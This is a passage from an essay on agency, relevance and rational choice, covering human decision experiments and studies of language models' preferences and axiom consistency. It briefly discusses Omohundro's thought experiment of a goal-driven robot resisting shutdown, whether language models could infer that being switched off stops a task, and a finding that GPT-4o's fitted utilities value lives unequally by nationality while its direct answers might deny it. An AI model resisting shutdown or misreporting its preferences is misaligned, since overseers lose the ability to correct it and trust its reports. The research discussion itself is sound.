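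AI researchers know a version of this as the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow form in 1969: a program that reasons in logic needs explicit statements of what each action leaves unchanged, for example that switching on the toaster doesn't change the color of the tiles. The broader problem is how a machine can ignore what doesn't matter without examining it first. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates the scale with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider, more than there are particles in the universe. The problem is harder in a kitchen, where there is no fixed set of possible actions.

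Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully solve the problem of relevance, because the attempt leads to a regress. An algorithm needs a limited space of options to search. Choosing that space is another search problem, which needs its own limited space, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, they say, because the agent must first recognise that the rule applies.

This problem resembles the earlier regress about how long to think, and the same kind of answer works. An agent doesn't need to calculate what is relevant if evolution, training or habit has already shaped what it notices. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins, which they count as realising relevance. They add that the bacterium has no intentions or awareness, and that it inherited its responses after much trial and error among its ancestors. Training is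 also a kind of trial and error, so it could presumably shape what a machine notices in the same way.

Heylighen, who shares much of their view of life, thinks language models have "side-stepped" the frame problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, but a language model doesn't compare them all. It has learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and it builds the answer a few words at a time, giving most weight to the relevant parts of the conversation.

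### How a cell comes to have goals

Jaeger and colleagues would reply that a bacterium's responses serve the bacterium, while a program's responses serve somebody else. They base this on the way cells make themselves. A cell builds proteins and fats from food. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the right chemical conditions, which the membrane maintains by controlling what enters and leaves. The membrane is itself made of these proteins and fats. Every part depends on the others, and if the process stops, the cell dies. Biologists call this self-production *autopoiesis*.

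On this view, goals come from the process itself. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the process going, and a toxin is bad because it disrupts it. Nobody has to assign these values. By contrast, Heylighen notes that if a data centre lost power, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the supply, which is the staff's job.

This is a promising answer to the question, which Humeans left open, of what makes a disposition a value. A man who turns on every radio he sees gains nothing by doing so, whereas a bacterium would starve if it stopped swimming towards food.

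Metabolism explains people's goals less well, since people sometimes starve themselves for a political cause. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, allow for a second source of goals. A person's habits support one another and form an identity with its own standards. Someone who sees themselves as a philosopher wants to write good philosophy, whether or not it helps their metabolism. This explains the hunger striker better, but it makes restricting agency to living things harder to justify. If a self-sustaining network of habits can give rise to goals, it isn't obvious why the network needs a living body.

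Barandiaran and Almendros don't think current language models are agents. They require an agent to produce or sustain itself as a distinct thing, to get its norms from that process and to be the source of its own actions. A language model fails the first two conditions because people maintain it and choose what it is trained to do. It only partly fails the third, because although it acts only when prompted, a model that writes out a plan and then follows it directs its own actions to some extent.

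### Circles in a program

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that computation cannot fully capture the cell's circular organisation. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that any algorithmic model of a system organised this way must be incomplete. They compare this to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved. They also describe a "starting problem", in which no part of a cell can begin work until the other parts are already there.

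Circular dependence doesn't by itself prevent computation, however. Suppose a company with a profit of £110,000 pays its manager a bonus of 10% of whatever profit is left after the bonus. The bonus and the remaining profit depend on each other. A program can start by guessing that the bonus is zero and then recalculate it repeatedly, getting £11,000, then £9,900, then £10,010, and soon settling at £10,000. A simulated cell could likewise start with all its parts in place, as a real cell does when its parent divides.

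The critics concede much of this. Roli and colleagues report that researchers have already modelled Rosen's circular diagram in a program. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, sees no reason why algorithms couldn't emulate self-producing processes, and notes that simple grid-based programs have generated self-producing patterns for decades. Their remaining claim is that no simulation will capture everything a living thing might do.

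That could be true without limiting AI very much. A calculator can add up a company's accounts without simulating an accountant. The comparison with Gödel even suggests the gap might be small. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that relevant statements about numbers that don't fit the theory are extremely rare in practice.

### Mimicry and its test results

Jaeger would rename the whole field of AI "algorithmic mimicry". Besides self-production, Jaeger compares how organisms and algorithms relate to their bodies and their worlds. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the genes encode the enzymes that read them. Jaeger also places organisms in a large world and algorithms in a small one, in Savage's sense.

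Jaeger concluded from this comparison that algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but can't compete with people at using common sense, dealing with ambiguity, changing their frame of reference or setting their own goals. Jaeger saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon.

Some of these predictions now look wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models can explain jokes and have passed tests of common sense, including some designed to be especially hard for them. They add that models were improving so quickly that Chollet's puzzles needed a harder version in March 2025 and a still harder one that July. When they wrote, people still outperformed models on the new versions, but tasks easy for people and hard for models were becoming difficult to find.

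Jaeger could call all of this very good mimicry, but if "mimicry" covers any level of performance, we can't use the term to predict what a machine will fail to do. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation from real agency, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their account explains more about living things, such as how they maintain and repair themselves. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which tasks a machine can't perform.

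### Relevance as a design problem

Some computer scientists have used the theory of relevance to try to build better AI. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3CON, a system for answering questions whose evidence is scattered across more documents than a language model can read at once. The model writes a note on what each document contributes to the question, then rereads each document alongside the notes on all the others. Next it designs a table or other structure to suit the question and fills it in. A coding agent then uses the notes and the structure to find the answer.

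They illustrate this with the novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and ask whom Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. The captain's log, a separate document, ends with his plan to tie his own hands to the wheel. On the second reading, the model identifies the corpse as the captain. R3CON found all 13 victims, which none of the nine other systems in the comparison did.

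| Version | Correct on CorpusQA | Correct on Loong |
|---|---|---|
| Full R3CON | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| Without the notes on relevance | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Without the added structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Best of the nine other systems | 50.8% | 29.0% |

CorpusQA and Loong are sets of questions about large collections of real documents, such as financial reports. Removing the notes on relevance reduced R3CON's performance the most on both, so these notes seem to account for much of its advantage.

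The result is a problem for the claim that an algorithm can't work out what is relevant, because nobody told the model which passages mattered, and its judgement of a passage could change as it learned more. The result is a much smaller problem for the claim about goals, because people supplied the questions, documents and procedure. R3CON also got most of the Loong questions wrong. Jaeger and colleagues, whose paper helped inspire R3CON, allow that algorithms can superficially emulate the process. If the emulation keeps improving, though, their point will be about the nature of the process rather than how well it works.

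### Where an observer draws the line

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reject the idea that a system simply is or isn't an agent. They are reinforcement learning researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind. They start from a definition that Barandiaran and others published in 2009, and divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer has to make first:

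- Boundary: a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- Source of action: the same system can come out as an agent or not, depending on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

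Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their point about goals is similar to Shah's point about the twitching robot. If Abel and colleagues are right, the claim that only living things are agents is incomplete until someone specifies the frame. Barandiaran and Almendros use a frame in which an agent has to produce or sustain itself. Someone predicting a chess program's next move would do better with a frame that treats winning as the program's goal.

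Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A cell makes its own membrane whether or not anyone observes it, and that's a good reason to draw its boundary there. But this doesn't show that only things that make their own boundaries can pursue goals.

### Competence and interests

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish what AI can do from what it is. They use "task" for anything a machine can carry out as an operation and a person can carry out as an action. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent, but they warn that dismissing such systems as stupid machines leads people to overlook their dangers and uses.

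Performance is the right evidence for what AI can do. Researchers could give a robot unfamiliar objects and a problem, and see whether it improvises as well as a crow or a person. AI systems' inventions and proofs are also evidence. Facts about enzymes and membranes are relevant only if somebody can show that a particular ability depends on them.

Performance can't settle whether an AI system is an agent, because even a perfect score doesn't show that anything is at stake for the system. The answer depends on how the system maintains itself, where its goals come from, and the philosophical question of whether having goals requires self-maintenance. Whether a system can choose its own goals is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. Researchers could leave a system running without instructions and see whether it takes up projects and sticks to them. If it did, they could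 still disagree about whether the projects were its own.

Self-maintenance may matter more for whether a system has interests than for how competent it is. Heylighen argues that a language model can't suffer, because no input helps or threatens its existence. This is reasonable if feelings require a vulnerable body, but philosophers disagree about whether they do. Heylighen also infers that such a model has no drive to preserve itself or dominate anyone. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off in pursuit of a goal that somebody else gave it.

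Heylighen answers that the frame problem makes any realistic utility function impossible to compute, so no real machine could reason its way to such conclusions. But an agent doesn't need to compute a complete utility function to infer that being switched off would stop it from finishing a job. If language models have sidestepped the frame problem, as Heylighen says, they may be able to infer this.

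## Experiments on how people choose and infer

People count as agents under every definition in the last section, and they are the most studied general intelligence. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested whether people choose and learn as expected utility theory and Bayes' rule, respectively, require. People often do neither, though measuring how often is harder than it seems.

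### Allais's lottery tickets

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between option A, which pays 100 million francs for certain, and option B, which has a 10% chance of paying 500 million, an 89% chance of paying 100 million and a 1% chance of paying nothing. The second is between option C, which has an 11% chance of paying 100 million, and option D, which has a 10% chance of paying 500 million. Options C and D otherwise pay nothing.

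Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk missing out on a fortune. They also choose D, because 10% and 11% feel about the same and 500 million is much more than 100 million. The trouble with this combination is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize (in millions of francs):

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
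| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under the independence axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. A pays the same as C on the other eleven tickets, and B pays the same as D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

The algebra gives the same result. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring A to B means that

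u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100), so 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500)

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100)

No utility function satisfies both, however much the person dislikes risk. Savage himself chose A and D when Allais asked him. After rewriting the options as tickets, he decided that choosing D had been a mistake.

How many people choose this way depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It is most likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse, with more people choosing B and C, when option B moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes.

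The data that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected include a 1989 experiment by the economist John Conlisk with imaginary prizes in the millions of dollars. Of 236 people, 44% chose A and D, 7% chose B and C, and the rest were consistent. When Conlisk described the gambles to another group as a series of steps, only 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, with a top prize worth about $28, more than 90% of students were consistent.

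Random error makes these results harder to interpret. In another of Allais's examples, both prizes become less likely by the same factor. Suppose someone slightly prefers £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000. If both chances fall to a quarter of what they were, the choice is between a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000. An expected utility maximiser should still prefer the chance of £3,000, but the difference in expected utility is now a quarter as large, so a maximiser who makes random errors could choose the chance of £4,000 more often than before.

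McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) made this objection and asked people to put values on the gambles instead. They found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that asking for valuations creates biases of its own. They propose a stricter test of choices that counts only cases where the majority switches sides, because random error can bring a 70% majority down towards 50% but shouldn't turn it into a minority. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show Allais's effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data both figures are 10%, apparently because earlier researchers had mostly used amounts and probabilities that bring the effect out. So the effect seems to be real, but only for some gambles.

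### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, found that people's bets often don't fit any consistent set of credences. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely.

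If people prefer the bet they think more likely to win, the first choice means that

P(red) > P(black)

and the second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

No credences fit both choices. Changing the utilities doesn't help either, because the only outcomes are $100 and nothing.

People seem to avoid unknown odds. They know that red has a 1/3 chance of winning and "black or yellow" a 2/3 chance, but the chance for black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and for "red or yellow" anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The worst-case rule in infra-Bayesianism leads to the same choices because it compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

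In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described trying his examples on leading economists and statisticians, giving them time to think and to change their answers. Some obeyed Savage's axioms. Others, including Savage, broke them and stood by their choices, behaviour that Ellsberg called "deliberate and orderly". This was an informal survey of colleagues, but later laboratory experiments found the same pattern in other people.

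### Mistakes and considered choices

Savage revised his answer to Allais's choice problem but not his answer to Ellsberg's. If most violations are mistakes that people would correct on reflection, they are weak evidence against the model as a standard of rationality.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais's problem, then showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen. Violating the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted to follow, then gave them gambles that might tempt them to violate them. About three quarters of those who endorsed the principle behind the ticket argument then violated it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed this out, 34% of the violators changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and the other half did neither.

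*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports an experiment that found signs of bias in Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. The experiment could classify only about half of its participants. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one on purpose. Mistaken and deliberate violations therefore both seem common, and the balance between them depends on how researchers ask.

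### Do people go round in circles?

Circular preferences would be a more serious failure, since they allow the simplest money pump. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to produce them with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. But he expected them to choose the last gamble over the first, because that difference in odds would be too big to ignore, and this would make their preferences circular.

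He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Several did seem to go in circles. They usually chose the first gamble over the second, the second over the third, and so on, but they also usually chose the last over the first.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, pointed out that people can produce such results without having circular preferences. Suppose Nadia's taste in lunch varies. On a third of days she ranks soup above salad above curry, on a third salad above curry above soup, and on the rest curry above soup above salad. She then chooses soup over salad, salad over curry, and curry over soup on two-thirds of days each. Her choices form a cycle, like the company board's votes, although her ranking on any given day is transitive.

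This explanation can still fail a test. If someone picks soup over salad on 90% of days and salad over curry on 90%, both must hold on at least 80% of days. They should therefore pick soup over curry at least 80% of the time. In general, if P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Six of Tversky's eight participants broke this rule, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 resulting data sets showed a significant violation, both from the same person, and chance alone would produce two or three.

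The dispute continues. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that this method treats every choice as a fresh draw from the person's possible rankings. If people keep one ranking for a while and then switch, overall percentages can hide what they are doing. *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many people whose majority choices break transitivity in predictable ways. Nadia's majority choices also break transitivity, so such choices don't prove that anyone's preferences are circular at a given moment, and strong evidence of circular preferences is rare.

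This only partly supports the model, because an agent whose ranking keeps changing has no single utility function. A trader who approached Nadia on the right days could still use her as a money pump by charging a small fee each time she swapped one lunch voucher for another.

### Ten thousand gambles

Most of these experiments use a handful of gambles that researchers chose to expose problems with theories of choice. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. The researchers paid participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) had described a wider set from the same project, with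 over 240,000 judgements.

To test expected utility theory, Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted people's choices, rather than using one an economist had proposed. They then tested it on gambles it hadn't seen. They did the same for *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory, people can give a probability more or less weight than its actual value, and a loss can affect them more than an equal gain.

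| Theory | What the network could adjust | Problems where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each amount | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also the weight of each probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Also which of two value and two weighting functions to use for each pair | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything | 84.8% |

Expected utility does quite well here, coming within four percentage points of a network that could use any pattern in the data. Some pairs were easy, though, because one gamble was better in every respect. The figures also describe majorities, so they don't show how often any individual obeyed the axioms.

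The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which expected utility theory does not allow. The mixture captured most of this improvement by switching between familiar theories. One of its two weighting functions left probabilities unchanged, as expected utility theory requires, and the other exaggerated small probabilities. So people may use something close to expected utility for some problems and not for others.

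### Where people come close to Bayes

People's judgments fit the model much better when they combine evidence from their senses. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm high, that they could see and feel. The researchers could make the seen height differ slightly from the felt height, and could add visual noise to make the image less reliable.

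Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of roughly 4.7 mm. By sight, they could detect about 2.2 mm with a clear image and 11 mm with the noisiest one. If σ stands for the imprecision of each sense, the best weight to give sight is

(1/σ²sight) ÷ (1/σ²sight + 1/σ²touch)

The formula gives sight a weight of about 82% when the image is clear and 15% when it is noisiest. People's judgements shifted from sight to touch roughly as the formula predicts, and were more precise when they used both senses than when they used either alone. They presumably didn't do this arithmetic consciously.

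In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum found something similar in more everyday judgements. They asked 350 students questions such as how long a man of a given age would live, or how much a film would earn in total given its takings so far, and compared the answers with Bayesian predictions calculated from real records. Most 18-year-olds live into their seventies or beyond, so knowing that a man has reached 18 barely changes the prediction, whereas a man of 83 should expect to reach about 90. Film takings vary so widely that the best guess is a multiple of the takings so far. The students' median answers were close to the Bayesian ones for most questions, but they overestimated the reigns of pharaohs.

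The median of a group's predictions can be more accurate than the individual predictions. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that the students' median prediction would be much the same if each student remembered only a couple of relevant cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a group's predictions are close to Bayesian than that any one student had a full set of credences.

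Both experiments also supplied the hypothesis space. The answer was always a number, such as a height or a length of time, so nobody had to think of a new explanation. The results count against the claim that minds can't do anything like Bayesian updating, but they don't show where new hypotheses come from, which is Deutsch's question.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Matt Jones and Bradley Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), complained that many Bayesian models of the mind ignore how the mind works and rest on unchecked assumptions. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that modellers can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal by adjusting the prior, the likelihoods and the utility function after seeing the data. They added that modellers rarely check whether a simpler non-Bayesian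 theory would fit the data equally well.

The size-weight illusion illustrates this freedom. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Bigger things usually weigh more, so a simple Bayesian model predicts that the bigger object will feel heavier. In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams published a Bayesian model that produces the illusion by assuming that people also estimate the objects' density. Their explanation may be correct, but if Bayesian models can explain both the illusion and its opposite, the illusion alone is not evidence that the brain is Bayesian.

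Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in 2012 that Bayesian modelling is a framework for building theories, and that experiments test the individual theories. They also denied claiming that people are optimal. This defence is fair, but it gives up the more exciting claim, because a framework that can describe both good and bad reasoners doesn't show which kind people are. The best studies avoid this problem by fixing their assumptions in advance. Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately before predicting how people would combine them, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from public records.

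Resource-rational explanations raise the same worry about the effort of thinking, and work on *anchoring* shows how to avoid it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Falk Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues suggested that people start from a number they already have in mind and adjust it until further adjustment isn't worth the time. In a made-up example, suppose the starting number is 40 points too high, each adjustment halves the error, and the time each one takes counts as 3 points of error. After three adjustments, the error is 5 and the time counts as 9, for a total of 14. A fourth would bring the total to 14.5, so it is best to stop while still 5 points too high. If the time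 for each adjustment counted as 12 points instead, it would be best to stop after one, with an error of 20.

If anchoring bias comes partly from a sensible use of time, people should adjust their estimates less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for errors is higher. In two experiments published in 2018, Lieder and colleagues controlled both penalties, and people's adjustments changed in the predicted directions. This is decent evidence for the explanation. But sensible use of time explains why people stop adjusting early better than it explains why they would start from a number on a wheel.

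### From people to machines

Some people knowingly and repeatedly violate the axioms of expected utility theory, yet they are generally intelligent. General intelligence therefore doesn't require coherence, and we can't conclude that an AI must maximise expected utility just because it is generally intelligent.

Whether a much more intelligent agent would also violate the axioms depends on why people do. Conlisk's participants mostly stopped choosing A and D when he broke the gambles into steps, which suggests that the original version was hard to think through. A machine with more computing power might not have that difficulty. Ellsberg's colleagues, however, understood the urn and still disliked unknown odds, and greater intelligence wouldn't obviously change that preference.

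Comparisons between students and other people don't settle whether more intelligent people choose more consistently. When Huck and Müller offered small real prizes, 26% of a representative Dutch sample made inconsistent choices, compared with 8% of students. But Blavatskyy and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other people in how often they showed Allais's pattern or its reverse, after controlling for the design of each experiment. Being a student is also a poor measure of intelligence.

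Developers could train a machine on millions of gambles and penalize it for inconsistency, and Omohundro expected machines to rewrite their own preferences to make them consistent. People haven't had such training and can't rewrite their preferences. Researchers can also compare weaker and stronger versions of the same AI model. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that language models satisfy the axioms more often when they reason before answering.

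## Experiments on the preferences, beliefs and errors of language models

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that economists and psychologists devised for people. Models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring and start each conversation with no memory of the last, and researchers can sometimes inspect their internal calculations. Interpreting their answers is harder. A model could rank outcomes very consistently yet do nothing extra to bring about the ones it ranks highest. It could also have a firm goal yet fail at random when a task is too hard. Researchers therefore need separate tests for consistent choice, motivation and consistent failure.

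### Kayaks and asteroids

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, which had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which one they would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

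To turn the choices into utilities, they used a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around some average each time a choice comes up, and that the chooser picks whichever outcome is higher at that moment. A computer then finds the averages and spreads that best fit the choices. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ and variances σ², then

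P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, $10 has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then pick the kayak about 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%.

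Larger models also came closer to expected utility when the options were gambles. The gap between the utility fitted to a gamble and the gamble's expected utility shrank as models improved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also shrank when the gamble was only implied. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 should be an average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning.

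In another test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which one painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from activity inside the models, and did so more accurately for larger models. This is some evidence that the utilities are more than an "as if" description, although a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

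The rankings were fairly stable, and GPT-4o's hardly changed when the researchers asked the questions in seven languages or embedded them in software logs. Some of the preferences were disturbing. By the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though its reply to a direct question might deny any such preference.

This is good evidence that coherence rises with scale, but Omohundro's explanation doesn't fit, because nobody was exploiting these models and they weren't rewriting themselves. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because the models learned from much of the same text.

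Preferences can be inconsistent over time without forming a cycle. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, money n months away might be worth 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5n) of its face value. An agent with this curve takes $1,000 now over $1,300 in a month, because the $1,300 is worth only about $867 today. But if both payments are a year further off, it prefers the $1,300. Once the year has passed, it prefers the $1,000 again and will pay to reverse its earlier choice, even though its ranking may contain no cycle on any given day.

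### Which axioms hold

Tak and colleagues tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms one at a time. To test completeness, they asked the model questions such as whether it would take $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then swapped the order of the options. They counted a changed answer or a refusal to compare as a violation. To test transitivity, they used sets of three options, such as a lie that saves a life, a truth that results in a death, and a silence that also results in a death.

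The continuity test offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The chance of winning $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and a consistent model should switch from the $20 to the gamble only once. To test independence, the researchers mixed the same third prize into both options and checked whether the preference flipped. Reasoning before answering helped across model families and sizes.

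In the last two tests, the model had instructions to maximise its monetary gain, so the tests measured its arithmetic more than its preferences. If Allais had told people to maximise their average winnings, anyone who could do the sums would have chosen consistently.

In other experiments, Tak and colleagues did not specify a goal. A small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, still came close to maximising expected money. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance to unknown odds, much as Ellsberg's colleagues did. And when a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. So a utility function fitted to a model's choices may describe the model only under a particular prompt.

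Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a different set of tests on twelve models that answered without reasoning first. Each question described investment portfolios by their expected return and risk, and the model had to pick one by its letter. All twelve scored perfectly on two tests. They preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one with a lower return and more risk, and their preferences never changed abruptly when a portfolio changed gradually. Eleven of the twelve scored above 0.95 out of 1 on transitivity.

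The models did much worse at ignoring things that shouldn't matter. In one test, both letters labelled the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would pick each letter half the time. Several models almost always picked the same letter. Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, which shouldn't change the odds of choosing the first over the second. If adding it moves a model's odds from 3:1 to 1:1, they have changed by a factor of three, which gives a score of 0.5.

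| Model | Transitivity | Same portfolio, two letters | Adding a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

Buchanan and Foster call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle behind the third-option test, the weakest axiom. But in their own figures, eleven of the twelve models scored lower on the identical-portfolios test than on the third-option test. Neither test covers the independence axiom that Allais attacked.

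Choosing between identical portfolios by their letter does no harm. A preference for one letter could decide a choice between portfolios of nearly equal quality, but it rarely overrides a large difference. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. Like Mazeika and colleagues, they averaged each choice over both orders before scoring transitivity, which cancelled out the bias towards one letter. Someone using a model as an adviser usually asks only once, so the bias can still affect the answer.

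All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% over one with 12% and 35%, while Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the riskier one. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two risk attitudes they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched both.

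Of the axioms, these studies test completeness least well. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive a model was, but a perfectly coherent agent can be indifferent between many things. Tak and colleagues checked whether a model gave the same answer when the order of the options was reversed. Buchanan and Foster measured the probability that a model would answer with one of the permitted letters, which is closer to a test of following instructions. An agent with preferential gaps could pass all three tests by adopting a habit for choosing between options it does not rank. Thornley's extra-coin test, applied to outcomes that a model chooses equally often, would be more informative.

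### Preferring an outcome and working for it

In most of these experiments, the model only states which outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would also do better work to get an outcome it prefers.

They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas. Three areas concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fourth concerned government policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

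Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote two entries, one when the outcome at stake was from the top third of its ranking and one when it was from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without knowing what was at stake in either.

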